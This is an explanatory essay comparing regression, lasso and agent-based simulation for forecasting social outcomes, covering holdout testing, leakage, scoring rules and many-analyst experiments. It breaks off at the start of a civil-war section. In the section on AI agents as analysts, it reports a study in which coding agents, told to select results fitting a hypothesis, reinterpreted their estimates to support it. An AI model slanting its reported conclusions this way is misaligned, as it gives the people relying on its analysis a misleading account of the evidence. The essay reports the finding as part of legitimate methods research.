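# Machine learning, econometric and agent-based models for forecasting social outcomes: what is gained and lost by judging models on predictive accuracy

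## How the three kinds of model make a forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Finance ministries budget around expected growth and inflation, health services plan beds around the expected course of an epidemic, and aid agencies move staff and supplies when they expect a war. Three kinds of model produce such forecasts. An econometric model is a statistical model, usually a regression, whose variables and form an analyst chooses using theory and judgement. A machine-learning model is more flexible, and an automatic procedure sets its complexity by minimising prediction error on data held back from fitting. An agent-based model simulates many individual agents that follow behavioural rules and interact, and their combined actions produce the social outcome.

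The three kinds of model developed largely separately. Reguly, Maasoumi and Mátyás, in *Machine Learning and Model Selection*, trace the econometric tradition to the 1940s and the Cowles Commission, an American research programme whose members specified equations from theory, worked out which parameters could be determined from the data, and only then estimated them. Machine learning came mostly out of computer science, where researchers judged a method by its error on new observations, whatever its internal workings. Agent-based modelling goes back to work such as Thomas Schelling's 1971 study of how neighbourhoods segregate. Its users have mostly wanted to understand mechanisms, and *Perspectives* (2024), an essay comparing it with machine learning, notes that it has rarely been used to forecast real outcomes.

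An invented example shows how each kind of model works. A labour ministry wants to forecast next year's unemployment rate in each of 100 districts, and has fifteen years of annual records. Each row of its data pairs a district's measurements in one year with its unemployment rate the next year, which gives fourteen rows per district and 1,400 in all. The ministry sets aside the 200 rows whose outcomes fall in years 14 and 15, and builds its models on the other 1,200. Its baseline, a simple forecast that any model must beat to be worth using, is that next year's rate will equal this year's.

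### A regression with three variables

The ministry's economist starts from a theory of why unemployment moves. It is persistent, vacancies absorb the jobless, and districts that live off manufacturing suffer more when trade turns down. She writes this as an equation:

$$u_{i,t+1} = b_0 + b_1 u_{i,t} + b_2 v_{i,t} + b_3 m_{i,t} + e_{i,t+1}$$

Here *u* is the unemployment rate of district *i* in year *t*, *v* is the number of vacancies per 100 workers, *m* is the percentage of jobs in manufacturing, and *e* is everything the equation leaves out. Least squares gives the four coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between the predicted and recorded unemployment rates over the 1,200 rows. Suppose they are 1.2, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.02. The forecast for a district with 6 percent unemployment, 2 vacancies per 100 workers and 20 percent of its jobs in manufacturing is then 1.2 + 4.8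 − 1.0 + 0.4, or 5.4 percent.

The specification of an econometric model is the choice of variables, functional form, sample and estimator. Economists have long made these choices using theory, significance tests, and criteria that reward a close fit and penalize each extra coefficient. Storm, Baylis and Heckelei (2019), in *Machine learning in agricultural and applied economics*, note a difference from machine learning. Economists who forecast often hold out some observations to measure the error of the model they have chosen, but they seldom use those errors to choose it.

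### A lasso over 200 variables

A data scientist in the same ministry collects 200 features (input variables), such as past unemployment, wages, age structure, company closures and building permits. Some features can have little connection to economic theory. *Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025) reviews studies in which the volume of internet searches improved short-term unemployment forecasts, and one in which social media activity correlated with regional unemployment rates.

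Least squares would handle these 200 features badly. In the worst case, none of them has any bearing on next year's rate, and we can set the variance of the unpredictable part of unemployment to 1. Some features will still correlate with the outcome by chance in any finite set of rows, and least squares fits those correlations as if they were real. Under textbook conditions (independent rows, normally distributed variables), its average squared error is about 0.83 on the 1,200 rows used to fit it but about 1.20 on new rows, which is worse than ignoring the features. With only 300 rows, the two figures would be 0.33 and 3.05. Fitting chance patterns that do not recur in new data is called overfitting.

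Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, sets out the standard account of where prediction error comes from. For a new case,

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the error that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form, for instance by leaving out something that matters. Variance is the error from estimating the model on one limited sample, since another sample would have given different coefficients. Extra variables tend to lower bias and raise variance, so a model that gets the causes wrong can predict better than one that gets them right. If a variable is unrelated to the others, leaving it out raises the expected squared error by the square of the change in unemployment that one standard deviation of the variable causes. Keeping it raises the error by roughly the noise variance divided by the number of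 rows. The ministry's data have 1,200 rows and a noise variance of 1, so forecasts are better without a real cause if one standard deviation of it shifts unemployment by less than about 0.03 percentage points.

The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, makes this trade automatically. It chooses coefficients to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\Big(y_r - b_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{200} b_j x_{rj}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{200} |b_j|$$

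where *y* is next year's unemployment rate in row *r*, the *x*'s are the features and *n* is the number of rows. The left-hand part is the familiar squared error. The right-hand part is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, and the number λ sets how heavy it is. The analyst first puts all features on the same scale, since otherwise the penalty would depend on whether wages were in euros or thousands of euros.

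When the features are uncorrelated, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ at 0.05, a coefficient of 0.30 becomes 0.25 and one of 0.04 becomes exactly zero, which removes the variable from the model. At λ = 0 the lasso is ordinary least squares, and at a large enough λ every coefficient is zero, so the forecast for every district is the overall average. Ridge regression, an older method, penalises squared coefficients instead, which shrinks them all without removing any.

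The data scientist finds a value in between by five-fold cross-validation:

1. She divides the 1,200 rows at random into five parts of 240.
2. She takes one candidate value of λ, fits the lasso on four of the parts, and measures its squared error on the part she left out.
3. She repeats this until each part has been the left-out one, and averages the five errors.
4. She does the same for, say, 50 values of λ, keeps the value with the lowest average, and fits the lasso once more on all 1,200 rows.

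After 251 fits she might have a model with 23 variables. When several features carry much the same information, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps, so the 23 variables are not a list of the causes of unemployment. Reguly and colleagues explain that cross-validation gives an unstable ranking of the candidates in small samples, because every split takes rows away from the fitting and leaves only a few for the scoring.

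### A simulation of workers and firms

The ministry's modeller simulates the labour market itself in software. The same district with 6 percent unemployment now has 100,000 simulated workers, 6,000 of them unemployed, and 2,000 vacancies. Each time step is about six and a half weeks. The rules are a one-district simplification of those written for the United States in *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019).

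In each step every employed worker faces a small chance of losing her job, and every firm may open new vacancies. Each unemployed worker applies for one vacancy at random. For each vacancy with applicants, the firm hires one of them at random, and a vacancy with none stays open. With 6,000 applicants spread over 2,000 vacancies, about 100 vacancies get no applicants by chance, so about 1,900 people find work. If 1.9 percent of the 94,000 employed workers lose their jobs in the same step, 1,786 people become unemployed, and the unemployment rate at the end of the step is 5.9 percent. Eight steps make a year. Because chance enters at every stage, the modeller runs the year several hundred times and takes the average as the forecast.

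In this example, the modeller had to write down rules for what people do rather than fit a relation between past and future unemployment. A fuller simulation needs many more such rules. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), for instance, an unemployed person will not accept a wage below the average of her previous wages or unemployment benefit, whichever is higher.

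This work allows the model to produce indirect effects that the modeller did not specify. In the model of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, workers move between 464 occupations along paths estimated from job changes in the United States between 2010 and 2017, and automation shifts demand from some occupations to others. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides start with the same estimated probability of automation, 0.72. In the simulation, long-term unemployment rises by 19 percent among dispatchers and falls by about as much among pharmacy aides, because the two groups can move to different jobs and compete with different workers. A regression that used only each occupation's own risk of automation would give both the same forecast.

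These results come from a scenario and had not been checked against later data. They also rest on the strong assumptions that workers can move anywhere in the country at no cost, that wages play no part in who takes which job, and that total demand for labour stays constant. The assumption about moving would make the model unsuitable for the ministry, which wants to know how 100 separate districts will differ.

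The modeller must also calibrate the simulation by setting its parameters and starting state so that it matches data. The labour market model has three main unknowns: the rate at which workers lose jobs, the rate at which vacancies open, and the probability that a job-seeker stays in their old occupation. Trying 20 values for each would mean testing 8,000 combinations, with many runs of each because the results are random. *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network on simulated runs to infer the parameters from the model's output. The researchers had no real time series of the quantities in the model, so they tested the method on data that the model had generated with known parameters, and it recovered the right values. This supports the estimation method but gives no evidence that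 the model resembles the American labour market.

They also ran the simulation with 100 sets of parameters drawn from those the network rated most plausible. The runs fell into three patterns, from a calm labour market to a turbulent one in which jobs appeared and vanished at a high rate. Calibration can therefore leave a wide range of outcomes plausible, even when the simulation's rules are right.

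The three approaches ask for different things from the analyst:

| | Past cases | Measured variables | Behavioural rules | What must hold for the forecast to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | A few dozen rows can be enough | Three, which theory picks out | None, though theory guides the choice of variables | The three variables keep the same relation to next year's rate, and a straight line describes it well enough |
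| Lasso | Hundreds or thousands of rows | 200, all available on the day of the forecast | None | The patterns in the past rows persist, and a modest number of features carries most of the signal |
| Simulation | Enough to calibrate the parameters | The starting state of every district | All of them: firing, opening vacancies, applying, hiring | People and firms behave roughly as the rules say, and nothing important lies outside the simulation |

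### Testing on years that come last

The data scientist picked the model with the lowest cross-validation error out of 50. That error makes the model look more accurate than it is, because it was the lowest partly by luck. The ministry therefore set aside 200 rows at the start as holdout data, which the analyst keeps out of all fitting and all choosing between models, and uses once, to measure accuracy.

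Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalled a 1970s project to forecast ozone in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead, so that warnings could go out before the morning commute. He had more than 450 weather variables over seven years. He fitted large regressions to the first five years, pruned them by variable selection, and tested the result on the last two. The false alarm rate was too high, and he called the project a failure. He could not have found this problem by checking only how well the model fitted the first five years.

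Breiman tested his models on years that came after the training years, and this order is essential for forecasting. The data scientist broke it by assigning rows to folds at random. Suppose a recession hit the whole country in year 10. With a random division, the rows she fits on include about 80 of the 100 districts in that year, so her lasso can pick up the recession from them and forecast it in the other 20. In real use, nobody has next year's figures for 80 districts. This problem is called leakage. The model gets information in testing that would not be available in real use, so its accuracy looks too high. Some prominent claims about forecasting civil war depended on this kind of leakage.

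*On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (Cerqua, Letta and Pinto, 2024) tested how much a model's score changes when the rows are split at random or the predictors come from the same year as the outcome. It used records of 3,058 American counties from 2000 to 2019, and one task was to predict whether a county's income per head would fall in a given year. Models were scored by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a county where income fell received a higher risk score than a county where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had an average AUC of 0.759 with random splits or same-year predictors and 0.708 with neither. For 2009, the year of the Great Recession, the figures were 0.692 and 0.442, so models that had seemed useful in a recession did worse than guessing. All the algorithms ran on their default settings,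 so the AUC levels mean little, but the gaps are still informative because the settings were the same throughout.

To fix this, the data scientist keeps five folds but makes each one a later year. She fits on outcomes up to year 8 and scores on year 9, then fits up to year 9 and scores on year 10, and so on until year 13. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) also argues for moving the forecast's starting point forward like this, because with a single split, one outlier or sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a good one.

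Every feature must also date from before the year it helps to forecast. Statistical offices revise their figures, so a test on today's corrected series can use numbers that no forecaster had at the time. Using data vintages, the series as they stood on a given date, avoids this problem. The test should match the situation in which someone will use the model, so a random split by district is appropriate when the aim is to fill in rates for districts that publish none, as Cerqua and colleagues note.

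### Scoring the forecasts

When the rates for the holdout years are known, each model gets a score. The most common one is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between forecast *f* and outcome *y* over *N* cases:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - f_i)^2}$$

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is in the units of the outcome, here percentage points, and gives large errors extra weight. Errors of 0.3, 0.6 and 2.0 points in three districts average 0.97 points, but their RMSE is 1.22 points.

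An RMSE of 0.9 points may be good or bad depending on how much the rates vary. Holdout R-squared puts the error in proportion by comparing it with the error of predicting the mean for every case:

$$R^2_{\text{holdout}} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the model}}{\text{mean squared error of predicting the mean}}$$

If the model's mean squared error is 0.8 and that of predicting the mean is 1.0, holdout R-squared is 0.2. A perfect forecast scores 1, predicting the mean scores 0, and a model that does worse than the mean scores below zero. Because the measure uses squared errors, a value of 0.2 sounds like a larger improvement than it is. The RMSE falls only from 1.0 to 0.89, so the typical error is about 11 percent smaller. The mean is also an easy baseline to beat for something as persistent as unemployment. If copying last year's rate forward gives a mean squared error of 0.7, the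 model has a positive R-squared but is less accurate than that simple forecast.

Holdout R-squared also differs from the R-squared that regression software prints, which measures fit on the same rows used to estimate the coefficients. Shmueli found papers in ecology, finance and information systems that presented the printed figure as evidence of predictive power. The printed figure can rise while forecasts get worse, as in the example of the 200 useless features.

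Neither measure looks at how sure a forecast was. A ministry that has to hold money in reserve for benefits wants to know the chance that unemployment will pass 8 percent, and for that it needs a probability for every possible rate. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades such a forecast. Let *F*(*z*) be the forecast probability that the rate will be *z* or lower, and let *y* be the rate that occurs:

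$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz$$

The term in bold is 0 below the actual rate and 1 from there upwards, which is what a forecaster with perfect foresight would have stated. The score adds up the squared distance between the forecast and that ideal, so lower is better. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the absolute error. Suppose half the runs of the simulation end at 5 percent and half at 7, and the rate turns out to be 6. The simulation's CRPS is 0.5, while a single-number forecast of 5 percent would have scored 1. If the rate had been 5, the single-number forecast would have scored 0 and the simulation still 0.5. A forecaster cannot improve her expected score by stating probabilities other than the ones she believes.

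The three kinds of model produce probability forecasts in different ways. The economist can put a bell curve around her 5.4 percent, with a width based on the size of past errors. The lasso produces a single number and needs an extra procedure to turn it into a probability forecast. Storm and colleagues counted the usual lack of uncertainty estimates among the substantial limitations of machine learning. The simulation is run hundreds of times, but the spread of its results reflects only the randomness inside the model, unless the modeller also varies the parameters and rules to account for doubt about them.

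### Prediction and explanation as aims

Statisticians have argued for decades over how much weight to give such scores. Breiman described two cultures in his profession. The first, which he estimated included 98 percent of statisticians, assumes a model of how the data arose, estimates its parameters and draws conclusions from them. The second treats the process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well. Breiman sided with the second, arguing that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism and may be wrong if the model represents nature poorly. Several models can also pass the usual tests of fit equally well yet imply that different variables matter, and accuracy on a test set at least ranks them.

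Shmueli answered that explaining and predicting are separate aims that lead to different decisions at nearly every step. In her example of online auctions, researchers who wanted to explain the final price left out the number of bidders, because the price and the bidding influence each other and including it would distort the estimated effects of the other variables. Someone forecasting the price before the auction opens also leaves it out, but only because it isn't known yet. A forecaster working halfway through the auction should include it. She also noted that sailors long navigated by Ptolemy's astronomy, even though it wrongly has the sun circling the earth. She advised reporting both the explanatory and the predictive power of every model, since a model can be strong in one and weak in the other.

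The dispute matters in practice once the ministry wants to act on a forecast. Suppose one of the 200 features is the number of job-training centres in a district, and the lasso gives it a positive coefficient, so that more centres predict higher unemployment next year. The ministry opens centres where work is scarce, so their number is useful for forecasting. But anyone who read the coefficient as the effect of the centres would close them. The economist's regression does not avoid this problem, because adding such a variable can improve the forecast while worsening the estimate of a causal effect, as Reguly and colleagues point out.

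The effect of a new centre is the difference between the unemployment rate with it and the rate without it, in the same district and the same year. Only one of these rates can be observed, so the ministry has no holdout data for the effect. It can compute an RMSE for its forecast of next year's rate, but a low RMSE there is weak evidence that it has estimated the effect accurately. To estimate the effect, it needs a comparison that supports a causal interpretation, which it could get by choosing at random which districts receive a centre first. The simulation can produce a counterfactual forecast, which is a forecast of what would happen under a policy or condition different from the one in force. The modeller adds a centre, runs the year again and compares the results. The forecast's accuracy depends on the rule she wrote for how a centre affects a job-seeker, and past unemployment rates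 may have provided no test of that rule. Even a sound causal estimate may not hold after a policy change, because people can change their behaviour in response.

Setting next year's budget for unemployment benefit requires only a forecast of the outcome, so the model with the lowest holdout error is the right choice. Deciding where to open a centre also requires an estimate of the effect of opening one. In 2021 Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues proposed a way to combine prediction with the estimation of effects, which the Computational Social Science Lab's *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* summarises. They sort research by whether it describes a situation, estimates the effect of changing it, forecasts outcomes in similar situations, or uses causal relationships to predict outcomes nobody has yet seen. They call the last kind integrative modelling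 and find it rare. The ministry could do it by publishing the unemployment rate it expects in each of ten districts after opening centres there, opening the centres, and scoring the ten forecasts a year later.

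## Immigration and support for welfare: many analysts, one dataset, different regressions

The labour ministry's economist chose a linear regression with three variables. A colleague with the same theory and records might have added wages, left out the smallest districts or used unemployment from two years earlier, and would have obtained a different forecast. Several large experiments have measured how much such choices matter by giving many researchers the same data and question. The researchers estimated effects and made no forecasts, but an economist building a forecasting regression faces the same choices.

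The best-known experiment tested the old claim in social science that immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser used a version of it to explain why social security is less generous in the United States than in Europe. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams. They gave the teams answers from an international survey that asks whether government should reduce income differences and provide jobs, health care, pensions, housing and support for the unemployed. They also gave them two yearly measures of immigration, the immigrant share of the population (the stock) and the net change in it (the flow). The data covered 31 countries and up to five survey waves between 1985 and 2016.

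Each team first reproduced part of a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had found little support for the hypothesis. The team then submitted a plan for the models it thought best, ran them, and concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, did not support it, or could not be used to test it. Every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the result, so nobody gained by finding something striking.

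### How far the teams disagreed

Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates, from 1 to 124 each. With each team given equal weight, about 58 percent of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, 25 percent were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17 percent were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for stock and flow, which made 89 conclusions in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable. (The article prints 28.5 percent for the 23 supporting conclusions, but 23 of 89 is 25.8 percent.)

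Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain why the estimates varied. They read the code of every model and listed 166 decisions, 107 of which had been made by at least three teams. They used these decisions, along with the teams' expertise and prior beliefs, as variables in a regression that predicted the estimates. The research design accounted for 2.6 percent of the variance and the researchers' characteristics for at most 1.2 percent, and 95.2 percent remained unexplained. The model explained somewhat more of the differences between teams, leaving 82.4 percent unexplained, and of the teams' conclusions, leaving 80.1 percent. Neither expertise nor attitudes to immigration were significantly associated with the results.

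The unexplained variance, which the organisers called a hidden universe of uncertainty, need not come from hidden choices. They also generated 2,304 models by computer, combining known choices, and 23 decisions explained only about 16 percent of the variance in those models' results. A regression that gives each choice its own fixed effect will miss cases where dropping Eastern Europe matters for pensions but hardly at all for jobs. The organisers tried combinations of choices, but with 87 team-level cases they could include no more than seven at a time.

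The estimates also varied little in absolute terms. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out that 90 percent of them lay within 0.037 standard deviations of zero. After removing sampling error, they put the range at 0.014 on either side. In a survey with tens of thousands of respondents, even tiny effects can be statistically significant, so nearly identical estimates can be labelled differently. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), in *Reply to Mathur et al*, agreed that effect sizes deserve more attention, and noted that many teams had declared the hypothesis supported despite the small effects. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that two measures of immigration and six survey questions amount to several hypotheses. He added that the teams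 had largely replicated the 2014 study, whose own 174 estimates also ran from negative to positive.

Whether the researchers' politics affected their estimates is still in dispute. Before the analysis, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, found an average estimate of 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, and the gap grew to 0.085 once they adjusted for academic discipline, experience and team size. They argued that the 2022 analysis missed the effect because it held the teams' specifications constant, and a researcher's views would influence the estimate through the choice of specification.

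That argument is sound, but the result looks fragile. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the result to how the disciplines were coded. Four teams were each alone in their category, so the category's coefficient absorbed their results, and 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis dropped out of the comparison. When they changed the coding, the effect was no longer significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, quotes their finding that 81 of 84 alternative models showed no detectable effect. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusion.

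### Where economists' choices diverge

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) tested which choices cause the disagreement. They asked 146 teams to estimate how far DACA, a 2012 American programme for people who had arrived illegally as children, raised the share of eligible people working full-time. Each team made the estimate three times, with less freedom each time. If a restriction narrowed the spread of estimates, the freedom it removed had been a source of disagreement.

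| Round | What the organisers fixed | Sample size, middle half of teams | Median effect (percentage points) | Gap between the 25th and 75th percentile of effects | Share of effects significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the data source | 61,600 to 356,787 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 78% |
| 2 | Also who counted as treated and who as comparison | 18,981 to 48,125 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 60% |
| 3 | Also the cleaned dataset | 17,379 to 17,382 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 64% |

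These figures count all estimates equally. The study's headline gaps of 3.1, 4.0 and 2.4 points, which are weighted toward the more precise estimates, follow the same pattern. Specifying the research design brought sample sizes much closer together but did not narrow the spread of effects, probably because no more than a third of the teams applied the prescribed definition of the treated group exactly. Some used "16 or younger" where the instructions called for under 16, and others forgot to exclude citizens.

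Giving the teams cleaned data narrowed the middle of the distribution of estimates, but the fall in overall variance was not statistically significant. Estimates from identical data still ranged from −81 to +65 points. The teams used 333 different sets of control variables across 435 analyses. These choices had little influence on the estimated effects in this task, but the researchers doubt that this would hold elsewhere. Peer review and the teams' experience made no detectable difference.

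Other topics show a similar pattern. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow tolerance, but 74 percent reached the same conclusion as the original study and 2 percent reached the opposite one.

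### From a handful of choices to hundreds of regressions

A short count shows how ordinary choices multiply. Suppose an analyst of the immigration data considers five optional controls: national unemployment, income per head, social spending, and each respondent's income and education. Each can be in or out, which gives 2⁵ = 32 sets. She could use all 31 countries, only the rich ones, or all except Eastern Europe. She could measure immigration in the survey year, with a one-year lag, or as a five-year average. She could treat the answers as a numerical scale and use least squares, or reduce them to yes and no and use a logit model, which is designed for such outcomes. That makes

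32 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 576 specifications,

and with two measures of immigration and six survey questions there are 6,912. She could defend any of them to a journal referee.

If immigration had no effect, about 29 of the 576 estimates would still be significant at the 5 percent level on average, roughly half of them in the predicted direction. Because the specifications share most of their data, significant results would tend to cluster, with none in some datasets and dozens in others. If the 576 regressions amounted to only 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result would be 64 percent. An analyst who reports the specification with the lowest p-value is therefore likely to report a significant result even if immigration has no effect.

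Choosing variables by p-value also works badly for forecasting when an effect is real. Keeping a variable improves forecasts on average if its true coefficient is more than one standard error from zero, as follows from the comparison of bias and variance in the ministry's example. The usual test requires an estimate nearly two standard errors from zero. A variable with a true effect of 1.5 standard errors would therefore improve the forecast but fail the test about two times in three. When it passes, its estimated coefficient is on average about three quarters too large, because only overestimates clear the threshold, and the forecasts then respond too strongly to the variable.

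With a large sample, the test makes the opposite error, and variables that barely matter pass it. In a sample of 50,000 independent respondents, an effect of 0.037 standard deviations, the edge of the range that Mathur and colleagues reported, lies about eight standard errors from zero. Its p-value is far below one in a trillion, but the variable explains only 0.14 percent of the variance and reduces the root mean squared error by only 0.07 percent.

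Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, argued that large statistical studies of civil war had found many statistically significant relationships but offered little accurate guidance on where a war would begin. They wanted researchers to routinely evaluate models on out-of-sample prediction, and warned that policy advice based on significance alone could mislead.

### What a scripted pipeline fixes, and what it leaves to the analyst

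Machine learning seems to offer a way to avoid the problem of analysts choosing different regressions. The ministry's data scientist let a script choose the variables. The script fixes the set of models to search and the criterion for choosing between them, and anyone can run it again.

Sharing the code removes a large source of disagreement. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 coefficients from Brady and Finnigan's immigration study. With the original code, both matched the published figures exactly. With only a description of the methods, they matched at most about 1 percent, although they got the sign and significance right for 69 percent (Claude Code) and 78 percent (Codex). Neither Brady and Finnigan's article nor its supplement explained, for instance, how to treat the number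 that stood for "no answer" in the income data.

A script of this kind still leaves five things for the analyst to decide before it runs.

An analyst first has to choose what to predict, which could be one survey answer, a scale that combines all six, or a country's average. Analysts cannot use cross-validation to choose between these targets, because the errors are in different units and describe different things.

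She also chooses the sample, including which rows to hold back for testing. Immigration differs only between countries and years, so 31 countries and five waves give at most 155 distinct values of each measure, regardless of how many people answered the survey. If she holds back respondents at random, the model will have been trained on others from the same country and year. This leakage, which also affected the ministry's random split, lets the model score well without learning anything about immigration. Holding back whole countries, or the last wave, gives a harder test and may favour a different model.

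A third open choice is which features to use. The lasso selects only from the variables it is given, so the analyst still has to decide which lags to include, how to fill in missing incomes and whether to combine small categories. Huntington-Klein and colleagues' third round suggests that this data preparation can matter as much as the choices referees usually examine.

The metric can change the ranking too, since a model can win on root mean squared error and lose on AUC.

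Finally, the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws, determines which rows go into which fold, so a different seed can lead to a different penalty and a different list of variables. An analyst who tries ten seeds and reports the best score is searching for a lucky result, much like one who tries ten regressions to get a low p-value.

If 20 equally accurate pipelines were scored on the same 200 holdout rows and their errors were independent, the lowest mean squared error would on average be about 18 percent below the true one by chance. Real pipelines make many of the same mistakes, so the apparent gain from such a search would be smaller, but not zero. Experiments in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong* showed that reporting the cross-validation error used for tuning can seriously misstate a model's accuracy, a mistake that also affected published work on civil war.

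Machine learning therefore moves much of the analyst's discretion to the steps before the search. This is still an improvement, because analysts can rank forecasts of the same target on the same unseen rows, which they cannot do with rival regression coefficients. The advantage is greatest when someone else fixes the target, sample and metric in advance, as the organisers of a 160-team contest to predict life outcomes did.

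### The econometricians' own automatic method

Econometricians have also automated the choice of specification, without making prediction error the criterion. The British econometrician David Hendry and his colleagues developed an approach called general-to-specific modelling. The analyst starts with a model that includes everything that might matter and removes what the data do not support. Adding variables one by one to a small model is riskier, because the early tests are unreliable while important variables are still missing. Jurgen Doornik's program Autometrics carries out the approach in roughly these steps:

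1. The analyst writes down a general model with all candidate variables and their lags, and chooses a significance level, such as 1 percent.
2. The program estimates the model and tests whether the residuals (the gaps between the fitted and actual values) look like patternless noise. Residuals that predict one another, for example, suggest that something is missing.
3. It deletes the least significant variable, estimates the model again, and continues until every remaining variable is significant. It also follows other paths that begin by deleting a different variable, because the order of deletion can affect the outcome.
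4. It rejects a deletion if the smaller model fails the residual tests or fits significantly worse than the general one.
5. The paths may end in several acceptable models. The program combines their variables into a new starting model and searches again. If more than one model survives, an information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises each extra coefficient, decides between them.

The rate of false discoveries is predictable. If none of the ministry's 200 features mattered, a 1 percent significance level would keep about two on average, and a 5 percent level about ten. But a strict level also drops real but weak effects, and a variable with a true effect of two standard errors passes a 1 percent test only about 28 percent of the time. The 1 percent level is too strict for forecasting, and a level of around 16 percent comes close to selecting by Akaike's information criterion in a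 large sample. Autometrics either removes a variable or keeps its full coefficient, whereas the lasso would shrink the coefficient.

Autometrics makes the search reproducible, and it makes p-values more trustworthy by disclosing how many variables were considered. But the analyst still picks the general model, the sample and the significance level, so two users can reach different results. The approach differs from machine learning mainly in the role it gives forecast accuracy. Hendry and Michael Clements have argued that forecasts usually fail because the average level of a series shifts, and that a crude forecast that repeats the last value can then beat a model that describes the economy well. On this view, a bad holdout score after a sudden shift is weak evidence that a model has the wrong variables. It is still a good reason not to base a budget on the model's forecasts.

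### AI agents as the many analysts

Recruiting 73 teams is slow and expensive, and in 2026 researchers began to use AI agents instead. The agents write the code, choose the specifications and report a conclusion. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading data for one American fund, and they disagreed much as human teams do. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) compared six language models and found that the analysis could change between runs even when the prompt and settings were identical.

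*ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises a related experiment by Bertran and colleagues, in which effects, p-values and conclusions again varied about as much as in human studies. An AI reviewer judged 86 percent of the reports methodologically sound. Even among these, the results depended on which language model did the analysis and which persona the prompt gave it.

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the hypothesis and data that Breznau's teams had used. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from 20 randomly chosen human teams. The confidence interval included zero for 77 percent of Claude Code's estimates, 61 percent of Codex's and 59 percent of the human ones. None of the agents' models matched a human model on every recorded decision, but their estimated effects were mostly close to the human ones. The similarity may be partly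 because the agents could search the web, where the original study and its results are easy to find.

Telling the agents in the prompt to believe that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy left their average estimates almost unchanged. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, but the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19 to 26 percent, a difference within the margin of error. With the same instruction, Codex supported the hypothesis in 5 runs, up from 3.

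Most of Claude Code's shift came from how it interpreted the estimates. Under the neutral prompt, it cited a rule written down beforehand in half its conclusions, such as requiring four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. Under the new instruction, it did so in only two. Many runs set no criterion, and nearly all of those supported the hypothesis. A forecaster who has committed to a metric and a holdout set has such a rule, and can't reinterpret a poor score as a good one.

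Stated beliefs mattered more in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), where agents with opposing prior beliefs tried different kinds of specification and often reached opposing conclusions from the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The two experiments used different prompts and questions, so it is unclear which result is typical. A ministry using agents to check a regression could give them opposing instructions and see whether the estimate holds.

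## Civil war: machine learning's reported advantage and the leakage behind it

In 2010, Ward and colleagues asked conflict researchers to judge their models by out-of-sample prediction. The field's standard tool was then logistic regression. In 2016, David Muchlinski, David Siroky, Jingrui He and Matthew Kocher did so in *Political Analysis*. They compared three well-known regressions with a random forest, a machine-learning method, and reported that the forest was far better at identifying which countries were about to have a civil war. Other researchers soon reported similar gains, but nearly all of the advantage came from leakage.

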